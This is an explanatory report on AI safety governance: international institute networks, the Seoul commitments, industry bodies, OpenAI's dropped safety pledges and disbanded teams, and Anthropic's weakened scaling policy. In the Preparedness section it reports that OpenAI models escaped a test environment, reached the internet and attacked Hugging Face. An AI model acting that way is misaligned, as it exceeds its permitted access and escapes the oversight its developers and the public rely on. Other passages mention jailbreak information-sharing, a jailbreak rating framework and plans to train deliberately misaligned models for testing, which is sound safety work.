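The focus on measurement may instead have kept the US and other members in the network. President Trump's administration had refused to sign in Paris and had told its own institute to resist foreign regulation, and it might well have left a network with "safety" in its name. All ten founding members were still listed in July 2026. A government can stay on a list without doing anything, but the new guidance also builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2, so American work has shaped it. Still, nobody has shown that the US asked for the new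 name or would have left without it. Singapore and Canada kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes, and the US was evidently still willing to work with them.

The second reading fits the Network better, because the Network had less political purpose to lose than the first reading assumes. Even in 2024 its members described themselves as "technical organisations". The summits were meant to decide what to do about dangerous models, and most of the loss occurred there. The Network is now getting better at producing comparable results, just as the summits have stopped discussing what governments should do with them.

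### What happened to the Seoul commitments

At Seoul, 16 companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included a Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would list the risks the company considered severe, set thresholds above which they would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

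A company that published such a promise gave its rivals a reason to raise p in the 2019 inequality, their estimate of the chance that it would be careful. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. The commitments also carried no penalty, so they did little to change the payoffs.

By April 2025, two months after the deadline, 12 major developers had published frameworks, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a post by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore had not. A published framework also doesn't show whether a company follows its own rules under commercial pressure, and the summits have never set up a body to check.

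The promises soon got little attention at the summits. The signatories in Paris merely noted them, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention them. The Frontier Model Forum continued the work by holding a side event on frameworks in Paris and publishing four technical reports in 2025 on how to put them into practice, including one on assessments by outsiders. The most demanding promise made at the summits therefore now depends largely on an organisation that the companies themselves run.

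### The Partnership on AI: broad aims, modest influence

The companies had tried to organise themselves long before Seoul. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) presented it as a safety effort, but its stated aims were broader: to study and formulate best practices, improve public understanding and give people a place to discuss AI. Its research areas included fairness, privacy and reliability, and it did not intend to lobby governments, according to Fortune (2016). Six board members from nonprofits joined in 2017.

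The record matches those aims fairly well. A timeline in Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* lists a database of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, guidance on releasing large models safely and a framework for labelling AI-made media. By 2024, 16 organisations had reported on how they used that framework. Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on how to treat people who prepare training data. The Partnership has become more involved in policy since 2023 and helped to draft the EU's code of practice for AI. This is a clear change from its early reserve about governments, but it is not necessarily lobbying.

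The Partnership on AI's influence on its member companies is more doubtful. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, having found no sign that the Partnership had changed the companies' attitude or made them consult civil society more regularly. Baidu, the only Chinese member, also left, citing the membership fees and its own finances, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*. Access Now's complaint is one member's opinion, and the adopted recommendations are weak evidence against it, but a list of publications is not enough to disprove it.

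The Partnership's plan for 2027–2031 focuses on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. Severe risks were never its main subject, so this is not drift. It also plans a public tracker of organisations' efforts to develop AI responsibly, which may later include the AI summits' outcomes. Organisations will report their own progress, and a separate annual report will examine whether those efforts produced results. If the annual report names companies that broke their promises, it will provide part of the check that the Seoul commitments lack.

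### The Frontier Model Forum: a narrower club

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models. The table compares the plans in the founders' joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*) with the Forum's later record.

| Plan in 2023 | Record |
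|---|---|
| Identify best practices | 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by July 2026, mostly on biological risks, security and safety frameworks |
| Advance safety research, starting with a public library of tests | At least $9.2 million in grants, some of it for new tests; no public library among its listed publications |
| Share information among companies, governments and others | An agreement among member companies since March 2025; wider sharing still a plan in February 2026 |
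| Support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer | No longer among its mandates |
| Set up an advisory board with diverse backgrounds | None in its annual report; all six directors work for member companies |

The figures for grants and directors come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Both the companies and philanthropists contributed to the grants. One grant paid for a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research, which shows whether a model could help somebody who got stuck making a dangerous virus. The Forum's own revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, or $500,000 per member, which is very little for companies that spend billions on computing.

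Dropping the aim of promoting useful applications probably made the Forum more focused on safety. Its choice of risks is more debatable. In 2023 the founders wanted to coordinate research on how to oversee models that people cannot easily check and on how models work internally. Of the 24 briefs, reports and research updates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, only one, on monitoring a model's written reasoning, has a title clearly about overseeing models that might misbehave. Titles are a rough guide, and some of the first grants went to research on deceptive AI. Even so, the Forum's emphasis on weapons and cyberattacks resembles the American institute's list of risks more than the British one's.

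Sharing information is the Forum's most distinctive work. Member companies tell each other about ways to break a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), threats against their systems and signs of dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have used the information to make their models safer. Outsiders cannot check this, because the exchanges are confidential.

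In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were now using this channel to share information to detect distillation of their models by Chinese competitors. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had argued in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* that such copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real danger, especially if the copier lets anyone download the result. But the copying also costs the companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to US officials' estimates cited in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

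Because this work serves both safety and profit, it is weak evidence of which the members would put first. A better test would be whether a company shares information that could hurt it, such as a serious fault in its own unreleased model. One brief in 24 is also too little to show that protecting products has replaced protecting the public. The Forum's most recent large project, described in Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is much closer to its original purpose. The framework scores jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of task they work for, and how easy they are to find and use. With a common scale, companies can fix the worst weaknesses first and compare findings without arguing over what "serious" means.

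The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole, its executive director, promised Congress in June 2026 not to advocate specific policies. In the same statement, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". The advice may be good, but following it would also keep the Forum's own channel at the centre.

By September, three of the Forum's founders were planning a new body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan, citing a report by The Information. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not win enough support within the administration. They modeled the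 body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But a federal agency oversees FINRA and approves its rules, and brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public. The AI companies' version would have no government oversight, and the reports did not explain what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

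## What happened to OpenAI's mission and its safety teams?

OpenAI, one of the three companies planning the Standards Authority, promised in 2018 to stop competing with any careful rival that was close to building AGI, and to help that rival instead. None of these forums has asked its members for such a promise. For years OpenAI also told the US tax authorities that a need to make money did not constrain its work. By August 2026 it had annualised revenue of about $40 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

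### The promise to help a rival

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Its donors, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion.

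OpenAI's founding announcement contained little about safety, but the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy that Conn (2015) posted as *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely". One missing word proves little about what a company does, but it is a good reason to check old promises against copies that other people kept.

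Safety became much more prominent in the charter that OpenAI published in 2018. The company promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and said its primary fiduciary duty (a duty to put somebody else's interests first) was to humanity. It worried that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it offered to help any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would vary by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

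In terms of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the clause amounted to a promise of low enmity, since a company willing to help the winner would mind losing very little. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the features that gave the company the right incentives.

The promise was always going to be hard to invoke, because OpenAI would have had to admit to its own investors that it was losing. It is now unclear whether the promise still stands. The older charter, which contains it, is still on OpenAI's website, but none of the five principles in Altman's *Our principles* (2026) includes it, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going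 further. That leaves room for a pause, but the text doesn't specify a trigger or require OpenAI to give up the race.

Altman gave no reason for leaving the clause out, although in the same document he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. He could have argued that it would be a mistake to help any single project reach superintelligence first, since he now describes the bad outcome as one in which a handful of companies control it, and wants to put the technology in as many hands as possible.

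### The mission in nine tax returns

American charities describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans and capabilities openly |
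| 2018–19 | The same, without the part about sharing plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build general-purpose AI, and "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022–23 | The AI should be one that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and nothing else |

OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, omitted both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Altman had signed the 2023 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, on 13 November 2024 with both still in it, so OpenAI dropped them in the same year that it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The word "safely" had appeared only since 2022, although all the earlier tax returns mentioned safe AI in some form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed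 its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, mistakenly reported that every tax return before the 2024 one had contained the word.

The two deletions should be judged differently. The phrase about financial return had been doubtful since 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. It stayed in the returns for five more tax years, so removing it was mostly a late correction. According to the 2023 return, the nonprofit itself had shrunk to two employees and spent less than $2.9 million that year, while it controlled the companies that built ChatGPT.

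The loss of "safely" matters more, though the new sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 charter. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". But the charter also has a section on long-term safety, which the tax return lacks. Ebrahim, who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

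### Four teams

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI set up four teams to work on the dangers of advanced AI or on the company's mission, then moved their work elsewhere.

| Team | Period | Remit | Staff at the end | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 – May 2024 | Control AI much more capable than people | About 25 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Prepare OpenAI and society for AGI | Unknown | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
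| Mission Alignment | September 2024 – early 2026 | Promote the company's mission | 7 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | 2023 – July 2026, though OpenAI denies having disbanded it | Assess catastrophic risks and find ways to contain them | Unknown | Research leaders for each type of risk |

### Superalignment and its fifth of the computing power

Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their answers. This stops working once a model is so capable that people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* proposed building an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and having it work on the problem. OpenAI would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour, and train some models to have bad aims to check that its methods caught them.

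The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model controlled a more powerful one. This is a small version of the problem people would face with a superhuman system. The team had more ambitious plans but lacked the chips to carry them out, according to a source in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

OpenAI had publicly promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on the problem. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

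One of Kahn's sources added that OpenAI never defined the promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units a year for four years, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A share of 1–2% breaks the promise if OpenAI meant 20 or even 5 units a year, but not if it planned to catch up at the end.

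In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to work on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It closed its Superalignment team within a year, but it had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise, which would probably take a small part of the computing power it has now. It could show that it had done so by publishing the amount used.

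The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had been "sailing against the wind". Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account. They thought the team's access to chips got worse after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had started earlier. If that is right, the team was short of chips even when one of the company's founders was leading it, which reflects worse on OpenAI than a shortage caused by a quarrel between executives.

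Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They wanted to put more effort into models under development and less into theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the change seriously but granted that critics had reason to be sceptical. But the reorganisation changed OpenAI's research strategy as well as its structure, because the company had founded the team on the premise that methods that work on existing models would fail on much more capable ones.

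The departures went well beyond one team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department later chose to direct CAISI and then dropped, was among those who had left. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their exits. His figures are a critic's estimate, not a staff list, but Goldman names eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike.

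OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had made AGI safety one of its own aims, so losing nearly half the people who worked on it is a sign of drift, even if some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, are right that fears about AGI are overblown.

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause that allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said the company had never used it, but the threat alone could deter criticism, so the silence of other former employees is not evidence that they were content. Altman called the clause embarrassing, said he had not known about it and promised to change the paperwork.

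### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Its job, according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, was to think about policies that would help both OpenAI and society at large. Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at the company, and the team broke up at the same time. In a farewell post, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either.

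Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree with this assessment, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He left mainly to work independently, because the company's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write them. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. Kokotajlo was more critical. He described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what people could publish.

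The readiness team's economists moved under OpenAI's chief economist, and its other members joined other teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam had led since Altman announced it in September 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded that team too, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left the company by August.

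Neither team had much that an outsider could measure. Economic research and policy advice can carry on well in another department, and a team of seven that promotes a mission may not achieve much anyway. But any project that Brundage passed to Achiam lost its team twice in about a year and a half. A company's claim that a team's work continues elsewhere is worth checking again a year later.

### Preparedness

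The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and worked on ways to contain them. It shares its name with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rules for deciding when a model has become too dangerous to treat like earlier ones. In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI listed the framework among the year's achievements.

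In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. At the end of the month, the company broke up the Preparedness team, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic five months earlier to lead the team, moved to work on self-improving AI.

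OpenAI disputes this account. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson added that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and their disagreement over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team is partly about wording.

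The change to the team came only weeks after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nobody noticed for months. Then, in early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that its ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company called critical. So the framework could still make the company hold back after the team had been disbanded, or at least reorganized.

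### Does spreading the work make models safer?

Brockman argued that more powerful technology required "more robust" safeguards, and that the reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". There is a reasonable case for integration. A separate team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. It may also learn about a design decision only after the engineers have made it, whereas a specialist who sits with them can object while the decision is still easy to change.

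But integration also makes safety work harder to see. Outsiders notice when a company closes a separate safety team, but they probably won't notice when it gives the specialists in an ordinary research group less time for safety. Similarly, the accounts of integrated hybrids may not reveal a shift towards profit. Integration also makes it less clear who is responsible for overall safety. If a model is moderately good at both biology and hacking, someone who looked at both skills might worry, while two people who each looked at only one might not.

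Three kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the matter.

| Evidence | What is known | What would support OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Named owners** | Jain leads safety; the spokesperson did not name the leaders for each risk | A named person signs the assessment of each risk before a release |
| **Computing budgets** | A reported 1–2% for Superalignment; no comparable figure for the present teams | A yearly share for safety research, with a clear account of what counts |
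| **Power to delay a release** | OpenAI slowed one model in August 2026 but did not say who made the decision | Safety staff delay a launch against the wishes of product managers, and the company admits it |

The August slowdown is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it came after the reorganisation and presumably set the company back. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) mentions that OpenAI had also paused training by early October. But slowing down shows that the new structure works only if the safety staff insisted on it, and executives may instead have feared a scandal just before a share sale. The reason is harder to find out because Glaese is responsible for both researchers and safety staff, and may resolve their disputes about a model without anybody outside hearing of them.

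### What later critics said

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He was concerned more with the company's habits than with its teams, and told NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

Robinson criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as arguing that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because the company needs failures in order to learn. Such failures are tolerable while they are small, but they grow as models become more capable. Robinson wanted the sort of rigour people expect from nuclear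 power plants.

Altman had defended gradual release in April. He argued that OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, had proved misplaced, and that society needs time to get used to each level of capability, which it cannot do if laboratories keep their models private. Both arguments are sound for faults that show up in ordinary use and do limited damage. They are much weaker for the attack on Hugging Face, which Robinson cited, because the models involved were still being tested and gradual release cannot protect the public from something that happens before release.

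OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that around the same time, the company fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", and that the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the case involved the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. It had also reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI accused Beiermeister of discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false", and the company denied that her firing was linked to her objections.

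Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either dispute, and most companies would dismiss people who leaked secrets. The resignations are better evidence than the dismissals because people who resign choose what to give up and usually explain why, but those who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff. Altman has a simpler explanation for the departures. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, a Decoder article citing the *New Yorker*, reports him saying that his "vibes" do not fit much of traditional AI safety. He added that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

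### From a military ban to a Pentagon deal

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril on systems to protect soldiers from drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

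OpenAI took a larger step on 28 February 2026, when it made a deal with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Desmarais, and OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon work.

Military work is not clearly a departure from OpenAI's founding mission. The charter does not mention it, though OpenAI did promise in the charter to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". People disagree about whether defending soldiers against drones, or helping one country's armed forces in general, does either. OpenAI did reverse a rule in its usage policy within about two years, but a usage policy is a much weaker commitment than a charter.

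The February deal raises a different problem, more to do with coordination. In the inequality by Askell and colleagues, b is a company's payoff when only it is careful. Anthropic held to a limit and lost government business, which a rival took up at once. This lowered b for every developer considering a similar limit, though the customers who switched to Claude offset the drop a little. How far this counts against OpenAI depends on the deal's terms. If OpenAI accepted uses that Anthropic had refused, it undercut a more careful rival, which is close to the opposite of what it promised in 2018. If it obtained similar limits, it may have shown that the government would accept them.

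### The six signs at OpenAI

| Sign | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Written mandate** | "Safely" is gone from the tax returns; the promise to help a rival is missing from the 2026 principles but still in the charter | Clear drift |
| **Tasks and outputs** | Tests for dangerous capabilities continue; the separate programme on superhuman AI lasted less than a year | Some drift |
| **Money and staff** | Superalignment got far less computing power than promised, and nearly half of the AGI safety staff left in 2024 | Clear drift in 2024, unknown since |
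| **Reporting line and appointments** | Safety teams answer to an executive who is also responsible for research | Some drift |
| **Partners and access** | The British and American institutes still test its models; former staff complain of limits on publishing | Mixed |
| **Conduct in a conflict** | It refused chips to its own safety team, but slowed a model that had reached a critical threshold | Mixed |

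OpenAI can fairly describe some of these changes as adaptation. As early as 2018, it expected to need "substantial resources", and a laboratory that could not pay for chips would have had little influence over how others built AGI. That justifies raising money and selling products, but it does not explain why a company raising billions could not give a team of 25 the computing power it had publicly promised them, or why it had to drop its promise to help a rival.

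Kokotajlo's explanation does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith. Which views seem reasonable inside a company depends on what most of its staff believe and what they stand to gain, so it is not surprising when staff conclude that humanity will be better off if their company wins. A company that believes this can cut its safety research, take a rival's contract and drop its promise to stand aside, and still think it is serving the mission.

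## Have Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept to their founding commitments?

Two of OpenAI's main rivals also began with promises about how they would handle powerful AI. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the founders of DeepMind asked for conditions when they sold their company to Google in 2014. Both companies have since dropped some of their most important promises. Anthropic has also kept others even when doing so hurt the company, while Google's best example of this dates from 2018.

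### What the founders wanted

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, then left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In a 2023 interview with *Fortune*, he said the group strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that size alone would not make them safe. He later said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to build your own with people you trust. The founders' belief that bigger models are better gave them a reason to build such models, so they did not leave in order to slow AI down.

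In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, the company probably gave up the chance to launch a popular chatbot before ChatGPT.

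Some people took this as a promise never to push the frontier. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls complaining to Anthropic staff that the company had broken the promise, and says many of them denied that anyone had made it. The 2023 text supports the staff, since it describes a policy but makes no pledge. The policy did not last, however. In March 2024 Anthropic advertised its Claude 3 models as setting new industry benchmarks. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is now to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

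DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted to build general AI and use it to solve other problems. They sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million, which gave them far more computing power than they could have bought themselves. In return, they asked Google to set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military and surveillance work. Unlike Anthropic's early commitments, which restrained Anthropic itself, these restrained Google, which had much more power than the founders.

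### A promise to pause, version by version

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The table compares what each version of the policy said Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready in time.

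| Version | If safeguards fell behind | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | Pause training of more powerful models, except perhaps in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly | – |
| **2.0**, October 2024 | Still no training or release without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic might lower the requirements if a rival passed a threshold without similar ones | A year's experience had shown a need for flexibility |
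| **2.2**, May 2025 | The same, but the main security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic called it a minor revision |
| **3.0**, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; the company publishes its plans and any gaps in its safeguards | Unclear test results, politics hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could not build alone |
| **3.1 to 3.4**, April to July 2026 | Still no such promise, though Anthropic remains free to pause | Clearer wording and revised thresholds |

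Anthropic's original scaling policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But the exception had widened in 2024, when an ordinary competitor could be enough to loosen rules that had previously required something like a rogue state.

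Anthropic made some of the smaller changes after having difficulty meeting its own policy. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting models to perform at their best. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that rushing makes the tests worse, which is sensible, but a three-day delay hardly requires three more months. The change to the security standard took effect eight days before Anthropic released the first model that had to meet it.

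*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls the February 2026 rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update so far. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) was fairly candid about what had gone wrong. The company had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, and hoped that clear results would persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, though the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

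The safeguards for later models were also a problem. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, and it deserves some credit for refusing. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is better to break a commitment openly in advance than silently later.

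Still, the reasons do not justify the change very well. The old policy already required Anthropic to wait if nobody could yet build adequate safeguards, and the company had foreseen in 2023 that it might be unable to build the later ones by itself. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation for the change. But competition was not new, and a promise to pause only matters when rivals are competing and the law doesn't already require a pause.

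The same LessWrong commenter reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the public wording. Anyone who had judged Anthropic more likely to be careful because of such assurances had to lower that estimate again.

*Time* reported that under version 3.0 Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This promise has some value, since a company with a comfortable lead has time to wait. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when a rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic could most easily decide that the promise does not apply.

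### The threshold for faster research

The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in a single year, provided AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

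In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The nonprofit METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

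The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is below two, but a reader would not have guessed that Anthropic was within 2% of its own warning threshold. The report also did not indicate how uncertain Anthropic's staff were about whether they had crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The review therefore shows that Anthropic was less informative than it should have been, but not that it hid a known danger.

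METR had raised a related concern in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February report. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

By October, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Its main analysis used a score that combines many benchmarks, and the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team assumed task difficulty was distributed. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

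Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that software improvements would have to come two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from more computing power. Finding those improvements takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows as before, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

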